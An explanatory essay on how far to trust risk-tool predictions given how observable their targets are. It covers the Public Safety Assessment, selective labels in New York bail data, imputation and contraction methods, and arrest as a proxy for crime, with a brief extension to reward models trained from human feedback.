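# Trusting model outputs in proportion to how observable their targets are

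## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning models make predictions by finding patterns in records of past cases. One system often makes several predictions at once, and the records behind them can differ a good deal in quality. Some records show the event the user cares about, while others show a stand-in because nobody can observe the event itself reliably. Should someone who receives these predictions give more weight to the ones whose outcomes are easier to observe? Researchers have worked on parts of this question mainly in criminal justice, where courts use statistical tools to help decide whom to release before trial. The same question arises for AI systems that learn from human feedback.

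### Three scores for one decision

Suppose police arrest a man of 22 and book him into jail. A judge has to decide whether to release him before trial and, if so, on what conditions. In some American jurisdictions the judge sees the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that a philanthropy, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), developed in 2013. Staff fill in nine factors about the man, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts use the tool. The factors include his age, whether the current charge is violent, any charge already pending, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Four of the nine produce a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, and seven produce a score on the same scale for a new arrest. Five determine whether he gets a "violence flag", which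 marks a raised likelihood of arrest for a violent offense.

The researchers who built the tool used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000, according to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*. Under the conditions of use it lists, courts must report the three results separately and may not merge them. Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge keeps discretion. The people who draw up the table or the judge must therefore decide how much each score counts.

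The outcomes behind the scores are recorded in different ways. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines a failure to appear as a released person missing at least one hearing before the case ended, with the court responding by issuing a warrant, a summons or something similar. The court that keeps the record sees the absence directly. The manual defines a new criminal arrest as police arresting or citing the person during release for an offense that can carry jail time. For a crime to enter the data through an arrest, someone has to discover it, and the police have to connect it to a suspect and act. If any step fails, the person's file looks the same as that of someone who committed no crime. The definition does not require a conviction, so the arrest of an innocent person counts as much as any other.

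The score's name has changed. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) described the tool as predicting whether a defendant would commit "new criminal activity", or NCA, and Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) used the same phrase. APPR now spells out NCA as "new criminal arrest". The newer name describes the data correctly, but the judge may want to know about something other than arrests.

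### Target, label and proxy

The *target* is what the user of a prediction wants to know. The *label* is the recorded value that the model learns to predict. A *proxy* is a label that stands in for the target but differs from it. *Observability* is how completely and accurately the label records the target. The symbols below follow *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of proxy labels in tools that support human decisions.

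| Symbol | Meaning | Missed court date | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Features: the facts that the model receives | Four PSA factors | Seven PSA factors |
| D | Decision | Release or detention | Release or detention |
| Y* | Target | Would this person miss a hearing if released? | Would this person commit a crime if released? |
| Y | Label | The court's record of a missed hearing and its response | A record of arrest or citation |

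The target depends on the user. A jail administrator who wants to forecast next year's bookings cares about arrests themselves, so the arrest record is the target. A judge worried about public safety cares about crimes, for which the same record is a proxy.

A little arithmetic shows what can go wrong. The model estimates Pr(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a recorded arrest given the features, while the judge wants Pr(Y* = 1 | X), the probability of a crime. Assume for simplicity that each person commits at most one crime and that police never arrest the innocent. Then

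Pr(Y = 1 | X) = q(X) × Pr(Y* = 1 | X),

where q(X) is the *detection rate*, the probability that a crime leads to a recorded arrest. Take two groups of defendants, and let 30% of each commit a crime on release. If police detect 60% of the crimes in one group and 30% in the other, the arrest rates are 18% and 9%. A model that predicts arrest perfectly well will rate the first group as twice as dangerous, although the two are equally so. (The numbers are invented.) Had the detection rate been 60% for everyone, the model would have understated the risk throughout but kept people in the right order. For this reason it matters whether *label error*, the difference between label and target, is *random*, meaning unrelated to the features, or *systematic*, meaning that it varies with them.

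The same terms apply to a newer kind of model, the *reward model*. Developers train many chatbots and AI agents by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare outputs and pick the better one, a reward model learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate any output, and further training pushes the AI system toward outputs that the reward model scores well. The label is a person's judgment, and the target is whether the output was in fact good, such as whether the code works or the summary is true. A rater who reads an agent's closing message but never sees the files it changed is judging under *partial observation*. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian, who wrote the 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*, calls work on parole classifiers and work on large language models "kind of the same project". The two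 are related, but the similarity has limits. Guerdan and colleagues treat annotators' ratings as proxies for broader qualities such as the toxicity of a comment, but they leave generative models and reinforcement learning outside the scope of their framework. Findings about bail scores may not hold for reward models, so they need to be tested there separately.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

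A target can be unobserved because its label is missing or wrong. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes both problems in a pretrial example, where the target is whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released. The data have no label for defendants the judge detains, and for those released they record only arrest or conviction, which may not correctly show whether the defendant committed a violent crime.

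Researchers call the first difficulty *selective labels*, meaning that labels exist only for cases in which an earlier decision allowed the outcome to be observed. It affects all three PSA outputs, because a detained person can neither miss a hearing nor commit a crime in the community. Missing labels therefore give a judge no obvious reason to prefer one score over another, but wrong labels might. The two problems also need different remedies. If a county released every defendant for a year, its data for that year would have no missing labels, but it would still omit undetected crimes.

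Guerdan and colleagues divide the ground more finely, into five sources of what they call target variable bias:

- *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between Y* and Y, as when arrest stands in for crime.
- *Intervention effects* arise because the decision itself changes the outcome. Detention or a condition of release may alter what a person later does.
- *Selective labels* are the blanks just described.
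- *Selection bias* arises when past judges released some sorts of people more readily than others, so that the surviving labels over-represent them.
- *Confounding* arises when judges acted on something outside the model's data, such as a defendant's manner in court, that also bears on the outcome.

When the decision has no influence on the outcome, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can occur, because the other four all depend on the link from D to Y and Y*. When a person rates a finished piece of text, no earlier decision has changed how good the text is, and Guerdan and colleagues classify such annotation tasks as ones where, of the five, only measurement error applies. If that classification extends to reward models, the work on wrong labels is the part of the pretrial literature most relevant to them.

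### The argument for weighting by observability

The proposal that well-observed outputs deserve more trust can be set out in four premises:

1. A model learns to predict its label, not its target.
2. The gap between label and target differs among the outputs of one system.
3. The harder a target is to observe, the harder it is to know how large the gap is.
4. A decision-maker should rely less on a prediction as the unknown error in it grows.

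Therefore a decision-maker should weight the outputs of one system by the observability of their targets.

Users forget that models learn their labels. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) use health care examples to show that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale. They consider this mechanism harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. APPR's own summary of PSA research replaces a goal with a proxy in a single sentence, listing community safety among the goals that the law allows a court to pursue before trial and then defining it in brackets as minimizing rearrest.

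The bluntest objection to that substitution is in the Partnership on AI's *Requirement 1*, part of a 2019 report that the organization's staff wrote with contributions from several dozen partner organizations. The report observes that data on whether a person committed a crime is generally unavailable, so toolmakers are tempted to redefine the goal as predicting arrest. It rejects this redefinition because a tool meant to gauge danger to the public must predict whether the defendant will commit an offense serious enough to justify detention. Arrest for any offense is a poor substitute, particularly when police stop, search and arrest different demographic groups at very different rates. Relabeling NCA as "new criminal arrest" does not meet this objection, because the judge still has to infer danger from arrest. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's developer, agreed with the report's list of principles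 in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019).

It is also fairly certain that the gap varies from output to output. Corbett-Davies and Goel put loan default at one extreme, where the recorded failure to pay is exactly the event the lender cares about. Arrests for minor drug offenses are near the other. They note that practitioners already act on the difference by training models on arrests for violent crime, which criminologists believe to be less distorted by race. The Partnership on AI draws a similar contrast between bank robbery, which banks nearly always report, and marijuana possession. Observability therefore varies by type of crime, and the PSA's violence flag may deserve more trust than its general arrest score on this ground alone. Missed court dates seem even more observable, but the Partnership on AI warns that they include both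 people who flee and people who could not find a ride, so they are still a proxy if a court wants to predict flight.

Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps in building a tool. A prediction model maps features to labels, and developers can test it on cases they held back from training. A measurement model maps labels to the target, Y*. Developers cannot test it the same way because no held-back case contains Y*, so it rests on assumptions that are often unstated. Good test results can therefore establish that a tool predicts arrests, but not how well it predicts crimes. According to Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, even most audits for racial bias in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), an analysis of recidivism scores, acknowledges that its own data measure offending imperfectly.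 Because many offenders are never identified, some of the people it counts as not reoffending probably did.

Still, a target can be hard to observe without being hard to know. If victim surveys established that police solve half of all thefts in every neighborhood, the arrest record would be very incomplete, but its error would be easy to correct. The Partnership on AI suggests using victim surveys to reweight arrest data in roughly this way. It adds that toolmakers would also need an accepted method of telling whether the correction had worked, and in 2019 it knew of no tool that had either the correction or such a method. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) takes a more modest approach. It represents the amount of label bias with a single parameter and calculates how large that parameter must be to overturn a given finding about a tool's fairness. A user can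 then judge whether a bias of that size is believable. The third premise is best read as a tendency, with exceptions wherever a second source of data exists.

The step from unknown error to reduced reliance has the least support in this literature, and writers who take it tend to reject reliance entirely. Mayson (2018), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, holds that risks nobody can measure without racial distortion "cannot justify state coercion". Some of the experts behind the Partnership on AI's report oppose risk assessment tools outright because they doubt that adequate data could ever exist. Both positions treat a prediction as either usable or unusable. The proposal here is graded, so it must specify how unknown error trades off against ordinary, measurable error.

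The PSA shows why that is awkward. Validation studies commonly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a scale ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5. In a 2020 study of more than 60,000 cases in Harris County, Texas, which APPR summarizes, both arrest scales scored above 0.60, while the scale for failure to appear scored 0.55. The failure-to-appear scale had the best-observed target but was the weakest predictor of its own label. A Harris County judge who went by observability alone would have relied most on a score that barely beat chance. The argument can still hold if it is limited to cases where other things are equal, which they were not in Harris County.

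## Outcomes seen only for people who were released

Missed court dates are a standard example of selective labels, the gaps that earlier decisions leave in a model's training data. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses them to illustrate the problem in bail decisions. The PSA output that predicts missed court dates is therefore no less affected than the other two, even though its target is the best observed of the three.

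Missing outcomes change what a model learns. A judge wants to know Pr(Y = 1 | X), where X is a defendant's features and Y is the outcome that would be recorded after release. A model trained on released defendants estimates Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = release), where D is the judge's decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this is the risk only among people with those features whom a human had already selected into the group with recorded outcomes. In a bail court, they are the people an earlier judge thought safe enough to release.

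### How much the detained could change the answer

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the largest study of the problem in a bail court. It uses records of all arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge made a release decision. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants. Of those released, 15.2% missed a court date, and police rearrested 25.8% before the case ended. The other 26.4% of defendants stayed in jail, so the data contain no outcomes for them.

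If the judges had released everyone, between 11.2% and 37.6% of defendants would have missed court. The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed court, which is 11.2% of all defendants. The lower bound assumes that none of the detained defendants would have missed court, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have, which adds 26.4 points. The same calculation works for rearrest.

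| | Missed court date | Rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among released defendants | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Lowest possible rate with everyone released | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| Highest possible rate with everyone released | 37.6% | 45.4% |
| Width of the interval | 26.4 points | 26.4 points |

The width of each interval equals the share of defendants in jail, regardless of how common the outcome is or how accurately it is recorded. Missing labels therefore give a judge no reason to prefer the failure-to-appear score to the rearrest score. In proportional terms, the failure-to-appear score is slightly worse, since the top of its interval is 3.4 times the bottom, compared with 2.4 times for rearrest.

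The interval's width varies between groups of similar defendants, because it equals the share of each group in jail. New York judges released more than 90% of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk, so the interval for them is less than 10 points wide. They released about half of the riskiest 1%, so the interval for that group covers about half the scale. Labels are therefore most plentiful for low-risk defendants, and those are the cases in which a judge needs the least help.

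Intervals of equal width do not guarantee equal errors. New York law told judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk of flight. If judges followed the law and predicted flight well, the people they jailed would differ from the people they released mainly in their tendency to miss court, and labels for missed court dates would be more distorted than labels for new arrests. The defendants' histories do not show whether this happened, because detained defendants had worse records on both measures. They averaged 4.3 earlier missed court dates, against 1.3 for released defendants, and 6.1 earlier felony arrests, against 2.1. Kleinberg and colleagues also count defendants who could not raise bail as detained, so some labels are missing because of a person's savings, which have little to do with a judge's forecast.

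### Borrowing outcomes from similar defendants

The obvious repair is to *impute* the missing outcomes, which means filling them in from people who look the same on paper. A researcher takes a detained defendant, finds released defendants of the same age with the same charge and a similar record, and assigns the detained person their rate of missed court dates. If 20% of the released group failed to return, the researcher assumes a 20% risk for the person in jail. In symbols, the assumption is

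Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = detain) = Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = release).

Economists call this *selection on observables*. It holds if, among people with the same recorded features, the judge's decision is unrelated to the outcome.

But judges see things that never reach the data, such as a defendant's manner and clothes. Kleinberg and colleagues give a stylized example in which judges notice gang tattoos on some young defendants, know that the tattoos predict trouble, and never release anyone who has one. To use invented numbers, say that 20 of 100 young defendants have the tattoo and would fail 60% of the time, while the other 80 would fail 10% of the time. The judges jail the 20. The released 80 produce 8 failures, a rate of 10%, and imputation assigns the same rate to the people in jail. The estimate for a tool that released all 100 would therefore be 10 failures, but the true number would be 20. A larger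 sample would not help, because no released defendant has a tattoo and the data don't include tattoos. Imputation becomes less accurate as judges get better at using what only they can see.

Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples require every kind of person to have some chance of appearing in the data. This may not hold in New Hampshire, where, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, defendants arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. For people whom judges always jail, a model can only extrapolate from other kinds of defendants, and the labeled data can't show whether the extrapolation is right.

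They propose treating agreement among experts as a label in such cases. First they train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because everyone's decision is on record. If a case's predicted chance of getting a label is below a small threshold (5% in their experiments), they enter the experts' implied forecast as though it were the outcome. They can then reweight the remaining labeled cases so that types of people who rarely get a label count for more. The assumption is that experts are probably right wherever they consistently agree.

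The researchers tested the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Workers decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome, whether the child is placed outside the home within 730 days, is known only for those calls. On the real data the method made little difference, because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to screen out. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly screened out many more. A model trained only on the observed outcomes then did badly on those calls, but this showed only when the test set included them. A model that tests well on released defendants may likewise do badly on those who were detained.

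Expert agreement is harder to use in a bail court. The method assumes that an expert's decision forecasts the same outcome the model predicts, but a judge who jails someone may expect either a missed hearing or a new crime, and the detention order doesn't show which. In the New Hampshire cases, the law may forbid release, and a murder charge is weak evidence that someone would skip court. Experts may also agree because they share a prejudice, a possibility that De-Arteaga and colleagues left for later work. The method also doesn't address facts outside the file, such as tattoos. Where these lead judges to differ, the cases stay in the ordinary labeled data, along with any bias they carry.

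### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues devised a technique called *contraction* that doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 100 cases, with no systematic difference between their defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. An analyst can use the model to pick the ten people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as if they had been jailed too. That leaves 80 people with known outcomes. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose its ten extra detainees better than the strict judge did. The calculation uses outcomes only for people who were released.

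The two caseloads have to be comparable. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, though New York does not formally assign cases by lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. Within these groups, the link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' characteristics was no stronger than random shuffling would produce.

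Contraction also depends on lenient judges being no better than other judges at spotting hidden risk. If the lenient judge in the example jailed exactly the defendants with gang tattoos, the 90 would be an unusually safe group, and the judge's skill would make the model look better than it is. The New York researchers checked this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then using it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been better at spotting hidden risk, the predictions would have been too low, but they closely matched the actual rates.

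The results favored the model. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing defendants in order of the model's predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with 2.8 points of extra jailing, or a 20.1% reduction with the full 6.6. The stricter judges could have taken all their additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group and the rest were spread across the risk distribution.

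Contraction can test only rules stricter than the most lenient judges. It cannot be used to assess the 17.1% of defendants whom even those judges jailed, and a reformer who wants fewer people in jail most needs to know about these defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which also uses the differences between judges to train a model, calls contraction a "heuristic".

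### What the New York study found

The best-known figures from the New York study come from a more ambitious simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on released defendants, using charges, criminal history and age but no other demographic facts. They then ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated jailing them strictly in that order, highest risk first. This policy would free some people whom judges had jailed, so they had to impute those people's outcomes. They used a separate part of the data for this to avoid overstating the model's performance. The 2018 journal version estimates that the policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both figures assume that judges follow the ranking in every case.

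A footnote explains that "crime" in the New York results means failure to appear in court unless otherwise indicated. The researchers trained the model on this outcome because New York law allowed judges to consider only flight risk. The headline 24.7% figure is a reduction in missed court dates, which courts record directly. The study also reports smaller reductions in rearrest under the same ranking.

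To test how much the gains depended on imputation, the researchers raised the assumed risk of the people whom the simulation would newly release and recalculated the gains. At each risk level, they kept the imputed rate for as many defendants as the most lenient judges had released, and multiplied it for anyone beyond that number.

| Assumed failure rate of the additional people released | Fewer missed court dates, same jailing rate | Less jailing, same rate of missed court dates |
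|---|---|---|
| As imputed | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times the imputed rate | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| All of them fail | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The reported reduction in missed court dates lies between 14.4% and 24.7%, depending on one's assumptions about people whom even lenient judges jailed. This range is much narrower than the one from 11.2% to 37.6%, which assumed nothing about anyone in jail. It still assumes that the defendants released by lenient judges are representative of others with the same predicted risk.

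The percentages in the bottom row also don't match the rates listed for it. The 2017 working paper lists the failure rate in this worst case as 10.49% of all defendants, against 11.34% under the judges' own decisions. That is a fall of about 7.5%, roughly half the published percentage, and the jailing figures in the same row have a similar discrepancy. The rates in the other rows match their percentages reasonably well. The model still beats the judges in the worst case whichever figure is right, but only by a modest margin if it is the lower one.

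The gains hold up because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. Releasing low-risk people from jail contributes less, and only that step requires imputation.

There is also some evidence that the judges' private impressions were of little use. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features alone. If judges drew useful information from what they saw in court, this copy should have done worse than they did, but it did better. To match the second most lenient fifth's reduction in missed court dates, the copy needed to raise the jailing rate by 4.7 percentage points, where the judges had raised it by 6.6. Models trained on the cases of single judges also did better than the judges, so the copy's advantage does not come only from averaging many judges' opinions. On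 average, whatever moved judges away from their own usual practice was closer to noise than to useful information. This makes imputation safer in New York, but does not show that it would be safe in a court with more perceptive judges.

A repeat of the simulation used data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time counting either a missed court date or a rearrest as crime. At the same release rate, the model could reduce crime by 18.8%. These data do not identify the judges, so contraction was impossible and the national estimate is less protected against hidden differences between released and jailed defendants.

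### Limits on what the detained might have done

Imputation assumes that released and detained people with the same features behave alike, while the intervals at the start of this calculation allowed them to differ in any way at all. Most researchers would find both positions extreme. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, a paper they have since revised, let the user choose something in between. Write δ(X) for the difference between the two groups' risks, so that δ(X) = 0.1 means that detained people with features X would fail 10 percentage points more often than released ones. Then

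Pr(Y = 1 | X) = Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = release) + Pr(D = detain | X) × δ(X).

Setting δ to zero gives imputation. Allowing any δ that keeps the detained group's risk between 0 and 1 gives the widest intervals. A researcher who sets limits on δ gets a range of possible risks for each kind of defendant and a range for any measure of the model's accuracy.

If detained people in New York would have failed between 0 and 20 percentage points more often than released people, on average and ignoring features, then the overall rate of missed court dates is between 15.2% and 20.5%, and the rearrest rate is between 25.8% and 31.1%. Both ranges are 5.3 points wide because the limits on δ are the same. Someone who thinks judges are good at spotting flight risk but poor at spotting future offenders should allow a larger δ for missed court dates, and would then be less certain about that rate than about rearrest,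 even though missed court dates are more observable.

Limits on δ can come from evidence instead of intuition. If cases are assigned to judges as if at random, releasing everyone would produce the same failure rate in every judge's caseload, so the most lenient judges provide the tightest interval. In New York, those judges release 82.9% of defendants, which would narrow the interval from 26.4 points to 17.1 for both missed court dates and rearrests. Rambachan and colleagues show that such random assignment supplies these limits, as do substitute outcomes that exist for everyone, such as a rejected loan applicant's defaults on other debts. They describe contraction as picking a single point from a range of failure rates that cannot be narrowed further without more assumptions.

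The researchers applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, where nobody knows whether people who did not take out a loan would have repaid it. Changing the limits on δ substantially changed which applicants counted as high risk. In an analysis that ignored hidden differences, an existing credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear, so a reader can judge whether differences of that size are plausible. The method requires every kind of applicant or defendant to have some chance of selection, so it cannot be used for people whom the law always keeps in jail.

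Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, return to the New York bail courts and aim for a single estimate instead of a range. If a judge released nearly everyone and received cases as if at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be almost exactly the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from the most lenient real ones. In an invented example, if misconduct among released defendants is 16% for judges who release 80% and 18% for judges who release 90%, a straight line reaches 20% at full release. They use this method to estimate average risk and its correlation with race and with each of the model's inputs, which is all they need to correct a linear scoring formula. The method allows judges to disagree about who is riskier, but it needs enough variation among lenient judges to make the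 extrapolation reliable, and the extrapolation always extends beyond the data.

They used these estimates to look for racial bias, which they define as a difference in average scores between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A conventional linear formula, trained on released defendants in New York, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher. Nearly all the inputs contributed to this gap. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues removed the racial component from each input and refitted the formula using the corrected estimates. This eliminated the gap and reduced the mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and outcome, by 12.1%. They attribute the gain in accuracy to the correction for missing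 labels.

The misconduct measure includes rearrest as well as failure to appear. Two defendants with the same misconduct potential are equally likely to have a rearrest or failure to appear on record if released. But if police detect crime at different rates among Black and white New Yorkers, a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same potential may still differ in how they would behave.

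## Arrest as a record of crime

The earlier formula linking arrests to crimes assumed that police never arrest the innocent. Without that assumption, an arrest can come about in two ways. For people with a given set of features, let c be the probability of committing a crime during release, a the probability of a recorded arrest and s the detection rate. Let f be the probability that police arrest someone who commits no crime. Then

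a = s·c + f·(1 − c).

Solving for the crime risk gives

c = (a − f) / (s − f),

provided that s and f differ. A model trained on arrest records estimates a. The records do not reveal s or f, so a judge who wants to know c has to find them somewhere else.

### Equal scores, unequal risks

If police arrest only people who have committed crimes (f = 0), a person's crime risk is their arrest risk divided by the share of offenders who are arrested (c = a/s). Suppose two defendants each have a predicted arrest risk of 0.20. Police arrest half of all offenders where the first defendant lives, so that person's crime risk is 0.20/0.5 = 0.4. They arrest a quarter of offenders where the second lives, so that person's crime risk is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The tool gives both defendants the same score, although the second is twice as likely to commit a crime.

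Wrongful arrests change these results only a little. If police also arrest 2% of the people who commit no crime, the two risks become 0.375 and about 0.78. The effect is larger for low scores. For someone with an arrest risk of 4% and a detection rate of one half, the same 2% lowers the estimated crime risk from 8% to about 4%.

If the detection rate s is the same for everyone, ranking people by arrest risk also ranks them by crime risk, but if s varies, the order can reverse. A defendant with an arrest risk of 0.15 and a detection rate of 0.25 has a crime risk of 0.6, higher than the first defendant's 0.4, despite having a lower arrest risk. When f is zero, the person with the higher arrest risk also has the higher crime risk, unless their detection rate is higher by an even larger ratio.

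More arrest data cannot reveal the problem. Suppose a developer tests the model on 1,000 new people like the first defendant and 1,000 like the second. Police arrest about 200 people in each group, as the model predicted. In one group 400 people committed crimes and in the other 800 did, but the test data contain only the arrests. A larger test would give a more precise estimate of *a* but leave *s* as uncertain as before.

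Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, consider an extreme case, a hypothetical tool that predicts rearrest perfectly. In their example, Black and White defendants reoffend at the same rate, but police rearrest all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the White ones. Auditors would find the tool 100% accurate for both groups and conclude that it was fair.

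The gap between arrest and crime also affects the common objection that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use COMPAS, a widely used recidivism tool, to argue that critics are measuring accuracy against biased rearrest data. They are right that a constraint can make predictions less accurate about arrests without making them less accurate about crime. But this doesn't show that the predictions become more accurate about crime, and they acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on whom police arrest.

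### How many crimes lead to an arrest

For crimes with a victim, an arrest usually happens after somebody tells the police and the police find the offender. Separate official sources cover these two steps. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, asks people in a large household survey about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. Using this survey, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. Police departments publish *clearance rates*, the share of known offenses they resolve. Police clear an offense by arresting someone and sending the case to court, or by "exceptional means" when they have identified the offender but cannot make an arrest, for example because the offender has died.

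The table shows the national reporting figures alongside New York City clearance rates from the City Council's *NYPD Clearance Rates*. Both columns cover 2024, but their offense definitions do not match exactly.

| Offense | Victims' crimes reported to police, US | Complaints cleared within the same quarter, New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Not in the survey | 46% |
| Rape (US figure includes sexual assault) | 24% | 36% |
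| Robbery | 73% | 43% |
| Aggravated or felony assault | 69% | 70% |
| Burglary | 41% | 33% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | 11% |
| Other theft (New York: grand larceny) | 25% | 13% |

Car theft shows why the two steps need separate treatment. Victims report it more often than any other offense in the table, but police seldom identify the thief. A city can therefore count its stolen cars quite accurately and still have almost no record of which residents steal them, which is the information a risk score depends on.

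The PSA counts only arrests during release, so a crime that police solve after the case has closed counts as no crime. New York's clearance rate rises from 46% to 82% for murder and from 43% to 56% for robbery if it includes every complaint that police cleared during a quarter, including those from earlier quarters. The lower figures are probably the better guide to what a pretrial label captures when cases close quickly.

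The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts national clearance rates at 47.4% for violent crime and 17.4% for property crime. The FBI excludes simple assault from violent crime, and by that definition victims reported 60% of violent crimes in 2024. Multiplying reporting rates by clearance rates suggests that police clear about 29% of serious violent crimes and 5% of property crimes.

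Arrest counts give a lower figure for violence. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) estimates 2.16 million serious violent crimes, and the FBI estimates about 414,000 arrests, or 19 arrests for every 100 crimes. The clearance and arrest figures should differ somewhat, because clearances include cases without an arrest and one arrest can clear several offenses. Both imply that detection is several times more likely for serious violence than for theft.

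These rates are per crime, but s in the equation applies to a person over the whole period of release. Someone who commits several crimes gives police several chances to arrest them. If police solve 10% of a certain kind of theft, a person who steals once has a 10% chance of arrest, and a person who steals ten times has a 65% chance of at least one arrest, assuming independent chances. Arrest data therefore miss one-time offenders more often than persistent ones.

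The victim survey also has errors. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated share of rapes and sexual assaults that came to police attention fell from 46% to 24%, and the share for robbery rose from 42% to 73%. The true shares are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. In 2024 the Bureau gave its old questionnaire to only a random half of the usual sample, which made the estimates less precise. The other half got a redesigned questionnaire. The old questionnaire gave an estimate of 561,000 rapes and sexual assaults that year, and the new one gave 911,000. Anyone who uses the survey to correct arrest data has to choose between these estimates.

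Detection also changes over time. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) reports in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* that murder clearance rose from about 50% in 2021 and 2022 to 66.5% in 2025. *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages* (2026) reports that robbery clearance in Baltimore rose from 35% to 44% in one year. A model trained before such a rise would predict too few arrests afterward, even if nobody's behavior had changed.

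Drug and weapons possession usually have no victim to call the police, so detection depends on whom officers stop and search. The New York tool that Lum and Shah examined was trained to predict felony rearrest using data on people arrested in the first half of 2009, when the city's stop-and-frisk program was near its peak. A federal court later ruled that police had applied the program in a racially discriminatory way. About 30% of the felony arrests in the data were for drugs and another 9% for weapons possession. In Manhattan there were 4.5 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.3 per 1,000 White residents. Lum and Shah could not tell how much of that difference came from enforcement and how much from behavior, because the data did not show which arrests began with a stop.

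### Violent offenses in 16 states

Tool developers often respond to these problems by predicting arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested how well such arrests track offending. They used incident reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each report records the offense, the victim, the offender and whether police made an arrest. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White, and dropped those that police had cleared by exceptional means. That left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three-quarters of them simple assaults.

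| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offense. This pattern, the reverse of the usual worry about biased policing, would make arrest data understate violent crime by Black offenders compared with White offenders. The type of offense mattered more than race. Police made an arrest in about seven in ten murders and one in four rapes. If one man were as likely to commit a rape as another was to commit an aggravated assault, an arrest-based tool would tend to rate the first man as safer.

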